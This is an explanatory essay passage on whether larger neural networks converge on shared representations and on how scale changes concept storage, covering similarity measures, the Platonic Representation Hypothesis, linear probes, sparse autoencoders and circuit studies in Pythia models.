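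His doubt about open-ended work is harder to settle. OpenAI's figures for research tasks show steady gains but large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks monitoring a training run, 35 percent of tasks launching one, and 25 percent of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. Code is easier to check than most work, so whether a computer can verify the answer doesn't by itself explain which abilities appear first.

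## Do larger models learn the same representations?

Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but they may still encode their inputs differently. If larger models encode inputs in increasingly similar ways, what researchers learn about one model's internals should largely apply to the next, and they won't have to study each model from scratch. The evidence so far supports a weak form of convergence, and much of it depends on how researchers measure similarity.

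### Three ways to compare two models

To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how each model's vectors relate to one another. If one is a vision model and the other a language model, they give pictures to the first and the captions of those pictures to the second. Comparing the vectors number by number wouldn't work, because one model may use 768 numbers per input and another 4,096, and even two models of equal width needn't put the same information in the same position.

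The simplest measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For every input, one lists the k inputs with the closest vectors in each model and works out what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average over all inputs. Here is an invented example with five pictures and k = 2:

| Picture | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
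| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sheep | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | sheep, dog | 1 |
| Sheep | dog, wolf | wolf, tractor | 1 |
| Tractor | sheep, dog | sheep, dog | 2 |

The lists share 7 of their 10 entries, so the score is 0.7. But random lists would share half their entries on average, because each picture has only four others to choose from. With n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1). The agreement about the tractor is also misleading, because the sample contains nothing like a tractor. If the sample also included a lorry and a ploughed field, one model might place the tractor nearest the lorry and the other nearest the field.

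Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs instead of only the closest ones. One subtracts the average vector from every vector, then fills a table K with the dot product of each pair of inputs in one model, and a table L with the same for the other model. The score is

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating all the vectors or enlarging them by the same factor changes nothing, but stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA while leaving every neighbour list as it was.

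A third approach is to fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. In model stitching, the early layers of one model feed through such a map into the later layers of another, and researchers measure how well the combination performs. Merullo and colleagues found in 2022 that a single linear map was enough for a language model to caption pictures encoded by a vision model. Fitting a linear map is a lenient test of similarity, because the map can stretch some directions and discard others.

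### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a large enough model trained on either should recover the same world behind them.

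"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models, using neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on many of 19 classification tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. The paper then compared vision models with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using the 10 nearest neighbours of each item and keeping the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text.

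The highest overlap, however, was only 0.16, about 16 times the chance level of 0.0098, so even the most similar models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to full overlap is noise or a real difference. With CKA, they saw only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because it may not matter whether two models agree on the distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

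They suggest three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on broader data leaves less choice.
- If one representation is best, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size.

They also derive convergence for an idealised learner that has to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b is

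ln[P(a, b)/(P(a)·P(b))] + constant

If two things occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, then pictures and sentences have the same co-occurrence probabilities, and a learner trained on either ends up with the same table of dot products.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. A photograph has many possible captions, and a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that information missing from one medium limits how similar the representations can become, and found that longer captions made them more similar. Their capacity argument also assumes that a single best representation exists, which isn't true of every network.

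### Networks that differ only in width

A narrower version of the hypothesis is that models with the same design and data learn the same thing at different sizes. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformers at many widths, mostly without repeating data. They used the μP rules to adjust training to each width.

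Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave nearly the same scores to the correct answer on individual test examples. Their internal similarity tables and attention patterns matched too, and the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between each network and the widest one rose towards 1. The necessary width was about 128 for one pass over five million small images, about 512 for ImageNet, and about 4,000 for one pass over WikiText.

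On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training but then fell behind, and the wider the network, the longer it kept up. Part of the difference came from random variation between training runs, which shrinks as 1/width. Averaging the outputs of several networks can remove this variation, but an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The wide network had therefore learned something that the narrow ones lacked, even though their representations looked similar.

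The match across widths depended on μP, and Vyas and colleagues did not find it under another common way of setting up wide networks. The match also weakened when they trained for many passes over the same 200,000 images. The networks' performance on those images then no longer converged, even at large widths.

### Same training, different solutions

Earlier findings suggest that a larger network, or the same network trained again, may not learn the same representation. In 2020, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare the layers within single networks. In networks that were very wide or deep relative to the amount of training data, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation, dominated by a single direction. This block structure differed between training runs, although layers outside it were often similar across widths and depths. Together with the effect of repeated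 data in Vyas and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that extra capacity makes networks more alike only if they have enough data to determine how they use it.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. The networks all used the same general method, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different mathematical building blocks and learned them in a different order. The task has several equally good solutions, so networks that each find one of the best can still learn different representations.

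Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show why more data may not help in such cases. They studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. If the compressed representation is stretched in any direction, the second matrix can undo the change, so the output and the loss stay the same. More data therefore can't rule out any of these versions, and the one that ordinary gradient descent learns depends on its random starting weights.

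In their experiments without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within a set tolerance, whatever the amount of data. With unlimited data, none of 500 pairs did. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples on. This supports the idea that a preference for simple solutions, here those with small parameters, can cause convergence. However, the preference came from the training method and did not grow with model size. Deeper networks trained on images were less sensitive to weight decay. Even without it, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after training on 250,000 images, contrary to the prediction of Shi and colleagues.

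### Correcting for width and depth

Huh and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, but size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

Width can inflate CKA, because the tables K and L of two unrelated models match to some extent by chance when the vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs. For random pairings, the average CKA is √(d_1·d_2)/(n − 1), where d_1 and d_2 are the models' effective dimensions, roughly how many directions their vectors really vary in. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05, and two with 200 would score about 0.20. Width doesn't affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which depends only on k and n.

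Depth can also inflate the similarity score between two models when the score comes from their best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score arising by chance is usually higher for the deeper models.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and found the best layer pair again each time. They set the threshold s_0 at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. A score s then becomes (s − s_0)/(1 − s_0), or zero if it doesn't exceed the threshold.

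They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

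Shi and colleagues object that the correction can itself create this difference. The threshold mostly reflects the layer with the highest effective dimension, which need not be the layer where two models match best. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score. The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, averaged over vision models:

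| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When fixed layers were compared instead of the best pair, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Trends measured with a version of CKA that has a chance level of zero also stayed almost unchanged. It is therefore too early to say that convergence in the overall arrangement has been refuted. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this comparison, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

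The size trend can also depend on how a few extreme activations are handled, even when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, where the hypothesis is best supported. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step and compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ with those of vision models, the trend reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

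### Neighbours without distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. They connected all 1,024 inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with model size. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little evidence about global structure.

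Larger models have more neighbours in common, but the distances to those neighbours don't match much more closely. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour a weight of e^(−m/τ), where m is the difference between the logarithms of its distance in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, the similarity score kept 86 percent of its value, which implies a typical mismatch of 15 to 20 percent. It kept 39 percent with τ = 0.1 and only 6 percent with τ = 0.01. The score must fall as τ shrinks and the test becomes stricter, but the link between similarity and model size also weakened.

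Two models could rank all distances between inputs in the same order and differ only in how much they stretch long distances compared with short ones. Shi and colleagues prove that two idealised learners with different training objectives differ in this way. But in 136 pairs of real vision and language models, allowing for any such distortion typically explained about 0.1 percent or less of the mismatch beyond what rescaling and shifting explained. The remaining mismatch comes from differences in which inputs the models represent as more alike.

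### A larger sample of pictures

All of these tests used about a thousand pictures, few enough for the tractor problem to arise. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 pictures but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the models share about one neighbour in 125. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections.

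Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 but a far smaller share of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours, k, to keep it at 1 percent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Among a million pictures, the trend with language ability disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1 percent. Huh and colleagues' trend therefore describes agreement about broad groups of pictures.

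Shi and colleagues agree that the choice of scale explains at least part of the collapse. They measured how quickly overlap falls for different kinds of model pairs. With 64 times as many pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much more slowly between vision models, and barely changed between copies of one 410-million-parameter language model trained from different random starts. So models trained the same way can agree in fine detail, unlike the tiny networks trained on group operations.

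Better captions don't close the gap between the representations of vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures, and the similarity between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, that similarity reached 83 to 92 percent of the similarity between two vision models, but it reached only 51 to 58 percent when the researchers compared the full ranking of distances. CKA gives most weight to a few directions in which the pictures vary most, which mainly separate broad categories.

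They also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models. Newer models did not follow the trend when the researchers measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, even when the comparison included only base models. The trend partly continued when they used a measure close to next-word prediction. Any convergence seems to follow pre-training loss more closely than general ability.

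### Human judgements and brain recordings

If models approach an accurate description of the world, and people have one too, models' representations should also become more like people's. The evidence for this is mixed, and the training data and objective often matter more than the model's size.

Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and that larger models match human perception more closely. Huh and colleagues reproduced this arrangement for 20 colours and got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours appear near each other in photographs. But colour perception has only three dimensions, so these results are weak evidence of how models represent richer concepts.

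In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of vision models with people's judgements of how similar objects are. In one task, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. A model's choice was the object left over after pairing the two whose vectors were most similar. Model size and architecture had almost no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect. A linear map fitted to human choices improved the agreement considerably, even on other sets of judgements. The models had encoded much of what people use to compare objects but gave it different weight.

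Brain studies usually fit a linear map from a model's activations to brain recordings, then test it on recordings left out of the fit. In 2023, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used this method with recordings of three people listening to stories and language models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, by about 15 percent in total. In 2024, Gokce and Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. As models grew, their agreement with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains levelled off, while their agreement with object-recognition behaviour kept improving.

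If the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the common representation, each factor that supposedly drives convergence should also make models more brain-like. Raugel and colleagues separated these factors most clearly in 2025, by training versions of one vision model that differed in size, length of training and type of image. All three affected how similar the models were to human brain recordings, and large models trained on everyday photographs came closest. Size therefore contributes, but how much depends on the images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language.

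Width also complicates these results, because a wider model gives the linear map more numbers to combine. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that such fits can inflate measured similarity to the brain. Testing the map on new recordings guards against memorising noise, but it doesn't show that a larger model organises information as the brain does. The odd-one-out test uses no fitted map in its basic form, and model size hardly mattered in that test.

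### Measuring the shared portion

To find out whether the shared portion grows with scale, an experimenter would have to change size and nothing else. One could train a family of vision models and a family of language models at five or six sizes each, with fixed data and objectives and several random starts per size. The quantity to track is

(overlap between families − chance)/(overlap between random starts − chance)

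where the denominator is the average for the two families. It shows how closely models agree when only the random start differs, so the ratio would be 1 if changing from pictures to text made no further difference. Using Koepke and colleagues' pairs of the same kind in place of repeated runs, the ratio among 15 million pictures would be only 1 or 2 percent.

The experimenter should calculate the ratio on at least a million captioned pictures, with k ranging from 1 percent of the collection down to ten pictures. The layers and the treatment of extreme activations should be chosen beforehand. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the models, so one collection wouldn't be enough. Repeating the experiment at a fixed model size, with more data or a different objective, would show how much of any change comes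 from these factors rather than from size.

If representations converge fully as models grow, the ratio should rise with model size at every k, up to a limit set by the information that captions leave out. If it rises only when k is 1 percent of the collection, larger models are becoming more alike in how they represent broad categories but still organise the details differently.

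## Does scale change how concepts are stored inside a model?

Two models can agree on which pictures are alike and still store that knowledge differently. As a model grows, at least four aspects of its storage could change: how many features it holds, how much their vectors overlap, whether each feature is represented linearly, as a direction of its own, and how the work is divided among layers. Researchers know most about overlap, which shrinks as models get wider. Anwar and colleagues list the question of linear representation as open. Many tools for studying a model's internals assume that features are linear, so a tool that works on a small model may fail on a large one if that assumption stops holding.

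### The linear representation hypothesis

In early word-vector models, subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the inner layers of language models. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that a text's internal vector f is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature:

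f = z_1·a_1 + z_2·a_2 + … + z_m·a_m

Here z_i is the strength of feature i in the text, and for most features it is zero. If the claim holds, adding more of a_i to the vector should strengthen feature i, which is the idea behind steering a model. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with f gives z_i with a small error. This lets a researcher, or the next layer, recover its strength in one simple step.

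For the second claim to hold, the space must be much wider. Suppose that k features are present at once and that their vectors point in random directions in a space of width w, so that any two overlap by about 1/√w, as in strong superposition. The probe for an absent feature picks up all k overlaps, which in the worst case add up to k/√w, so w must grow as k² to keep the error small. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the vectors can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If the features were read nonlinearly, w would need to grow only in proportion to k.

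Doubling the width therefore lets a model keep only about 1.4 times as many features active at once if it reads them linearly. But the total number of features it can store grows exponentially with width in Garg and colleagues' construction, so doubling the width squares that total if the number active at once stays the same. These are limits on what is possible and don't show how many features a trained model actually uses.

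### Straight lines, circles and spokes

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version. For example, strengthening one direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. But whether a feature appears linear can depend on how researchers define it. In a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white pieces with 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers trained the probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 percent.

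Some theory also supports the weak version. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simplified model of language to argue that next-token prediction and gradient descent both favour storing concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues point out that its proof covers only the last layer.

The best-known counterexample to the strong version comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which looked for features that need at least two dimensions and do not break down into simpler ones. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. The search excluded pairs like latitude and longitude if they vary independently, because they are then two separate features. It also excluded sets like dog breeds if each breed has its own direction and only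 one is active at a time.

To check whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions like "Two days from Monday is" and moved the internal representation of the day to another point on the circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. The larger models answered 29 and 31 correctly. A small model can have the same geometry as a large one without being able to use it for the same task, although these models differ in more than size.

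Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the circle of days is continuous. When they moved an early-layer representation around it at a constant speed in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day, then changed rapidly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle also stored the time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

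So the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a dial, which makes them more like ordinary features, even though their vectors share a plane. Engels and colleagues also accept that their circles are linear in a broader sense, because each lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is several hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

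It is unclear whether large models have more curved features than small ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" and suggests that growing capacity encourages features to share directions or spread over curved surfaces. It cites Engels and colleagues, who did not test whether such features become more common with size. Lee and colleagues list curved arrangements in models from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so they occur in both small and large models, but these examples don't show whether they become more common with size.

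### A direction for truth at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did compare sizes. They gave three LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements and looked at how the internal vectors for the two kinds separated. For statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts, the result changed with every step up in size:

| Parameters | How the statements separate |
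|---|---|
| 7 billion | by surface details, such as whether they contain "eighty" |
| 13 billion | by truth, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| 70 billion | by truth, in one direction for both |

Linear probes also carried over to new topics better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons judged whether Spanish–English translations were correct with over 95 percent accuracy. The probes were detecting more than probable text, since true statements containing "not" tend to be improbable, and probes trained on probability alone did worse than chance on some of the datasets.

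The causal evidence is less uniform. Marks and Tegmark shifted the vectors of false translations along the probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model toward treating them as true, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). When the direction came from both kinds of number comparison (the difference between the average true and average false vector), the effect rose from 0.26 at 13 billion parameters to 0.66 at 70 billion. When the direction came from statements about cities, the effect fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

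I don't think the table shows that large models are more linear. The smallest model also has straight directions for surface details, and the models seem to differ in how general their concepts are. A linear probe can't distinguish a concept that a model lacks from one that it stores in a curved form. Training a nonlinear probe as well would help, because a concept that only the nonlinear probe detects is probably stored in a curved form.

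The layers of a single model show a similar progression. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is at first opposite to the direction for their negations, then perpendicular to it, and finally the same. Larger models may just get further through this progression. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also reports weaker separation between true and false statements in the smaller of its Gemma and Qwen models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

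### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe finds a concept that the researcher has already chosen. To find features without choosing them first, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another model's internal vectors. It has n units called latents, each a candidate feature with its own vector. In a common version, it processes each internal vector in three steps:

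1. It computes a score for every latent.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies the vectors of the k remaining latents by their scores and adds them up.

Training adjusts the autoencoder until this sum is as close as possible to the original vector. Because only a few latents can contribute at a time, many come to respond to something recognisable, such as one topic or grammatical form. Researchers then name each latent after reading the texts that activate it.

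Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They found that the error follows a power law in n plus a constant, much like the loss of a language model. The table shows what their fitted formula gives for the share of the variation in GPT-4's vectors that the autoencoder misses:

| Latents, n | 32 active at a time | 128 active at a time |
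|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

With 32 active latents, it takes about 70 times as many total latents to halve the part of the error that adding latents can remove. The last row is an extrapolation and is as uncertain as any estimate of an irreducible loss. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggest it could come from noise or from some other kind of structure in the activations.

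The missing part can seem small or large, depending on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's vectors with the output of their largest autoencoder, the model's loss rose by only 1.8 percent as much as it did when they replaced the vectors with zeros. But the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. If GPT-4 follows Chinchilla's compute exponent, its reducible loss rose by about 43 percent. The compute comparison is more informative, because setting the vectors to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor autoencoder looks good by comparison.

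### Does the unexplained part grow with the model?

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models built like GPT-4. Judged by reconstruction error, the larger models in the series were harder to decompose. With 32 latents active at a time, autoencoders for larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly, with a worse exponent, as latents were added.

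The cause is less clear, because the comparison kept the number of active latents at 32. A larger model may have more features active at once, and then a limit of 32 leaves more of them out. In GPT-4, reducing the number of active latents from 128 to 32 lowers the exponent from 0.22 to 0.16 and raises the floor. A larger model that used more features per token could show the same effects even if every feature lay along a straight line. Separating the two explanations would require fitting the law at each model size with several different numbers of active latents. Those fits would also show whether the floor rises with model size, which a worse exponent alone doesn't establish.

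*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error that a sparse autoencoder leaves in reconstructing one layer of Gemma 9B into three kinds: error from features the autoencoder has not yet learned, error that a linear function of the original vector can predict, and the remaining nonlinear error. Choosing the active latents more carefully for each input reduced the total error but hardly changed the nonlinear part. More latents should reduce the error from missing features, but reducing the nonlinear error may require a different method.

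### Why the number of features depends on the tool

The number of latents in an autoencoder does not measure how many features the model has, because researchers choose that number and some latents never activate. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were in use in an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 93 percent of the 16 million in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which was for GPT-4. This difference reflects better training methods in the GPT-4 work and does not mean that GPT-4 has more features than Claude.

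The count also depends on k, the number of active latents. A language without the word "aunt" can use "parent's sister" instead, which makes its dictionary smaller but its descriptions longer. The same tradeoff applies to an autoencoder. With one active latent and unlimited n, it can give every vector its own latent and reach zero error without revealing any structure. Curved features can also inflate the count because, as Engels and colleagues explain, an autoencoder is likely to cover a single circle with many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) is about this case.

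*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which there would be a correct number of features. If a set of features describes every internal vector exactly, and the features occur in enough different combinations, then any dictionary with even one fewer feature must sometimes use twice as many features to describe an input. Descriptions would therefore suddenly get longer when the dictionary size fell below the correct number. Existing autoencoders leave so much unexplained that this jump would be hard to see.

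### One model family at many sizes

The Pythia models are well suited to studying how structure develops because they come in a range of sizes and have published checkpoints. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an autoencoder on the 12-billion-parameter model's vectors for exam questions and labelled latents for subjects such as physics and law. They looked for the same latents in nine smaller models. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5 percent of the labelled concepts, while the one with 410 million activated about 95 percent. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store these concepts.

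The jump may come partly from the method. To use one autoencoder for all models, the researchers rotated each smaller model's vectors to best match those of the largest. The angles between vectors also matched much more closely at 410 million parameters. A small model could therefore represent physics in its own way and still fail the test. The autoencoder was also tiny, with 512 latents and only one active at a time.

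*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also casts doubt on a sharp threshold. Using autoencoders trained on each model's activations, it found that features formed in much the same way in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

Other researchers have looked for circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters through 154 checkpoints and found that abilities tended to appear after about the same number of training tokens at every size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs per size and found that the same ability, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, appeared at random points in different runs, and on average earlier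 in larger models. The tasks differ, so the two results need not conflict, but with only one run per size, luck can easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

The clearest difference appears at the smallest model sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared five Pythia models on one task. The four with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 92.9 percent of the time, while the 70-million-parameter model was right only 30 to 67 percent of the time, and its circuits differed from the others' on several measures.

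The division of work between layers seems to change little with scale, at least among the larger models in the family. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) measured how many dimensions the vectors really vary in at each layer. Across the layers, this number rose to a peak and then fell, in a similar pattern for models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The peak was higher in larger models, but it did not grow in proportion to their width.

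### Tidier concepts, harder inventories

These results could mean that larger models store concepts more cleanly, because their vectors overlap less and a single truth direction covers more topics. They could also mean that larger models are harder to decompose, because an autoencoder needs more latents to reach the same error. These interpretations could both be true if a larger model stores each concept more cleanly but also stores many more concepts. They have different consequences for methods that researchers have tested only on small models.

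Probes and steering may fail on a small model because it hasn't formed the general concept yet, so they might still work on a larger one. Lee and colleagues stress that support for the "linear representation hypothesis" in one model need not carry over to another, though many of the 612 papers they counted using the term by the end of 2025 assume it to justify their methods. Researchers therefore have to find a concept's direction again in each new model. They also have to check that changing it affects the model's behaviour, because a clear picture, such as the circles in GPT-2, isn't enough.

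Good results on a small model probably overstate how well sparse autoencoders will work on a larger one, especially if the goal is a complete inventory of what the model represents. If an autoencoder misses a fifth or more of the variation in a model's activations, failing to find a latent for deception is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Reducing the missing share also takes more compute as the model grows.

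Circuit studies can start with small models, provided that the model can do the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the 160-million-parameter Pythia could do the task, but the 70-million-parameter one could not. Small models also take less compute to train several times, which shows whether a circuit is typical or an accident of one run.
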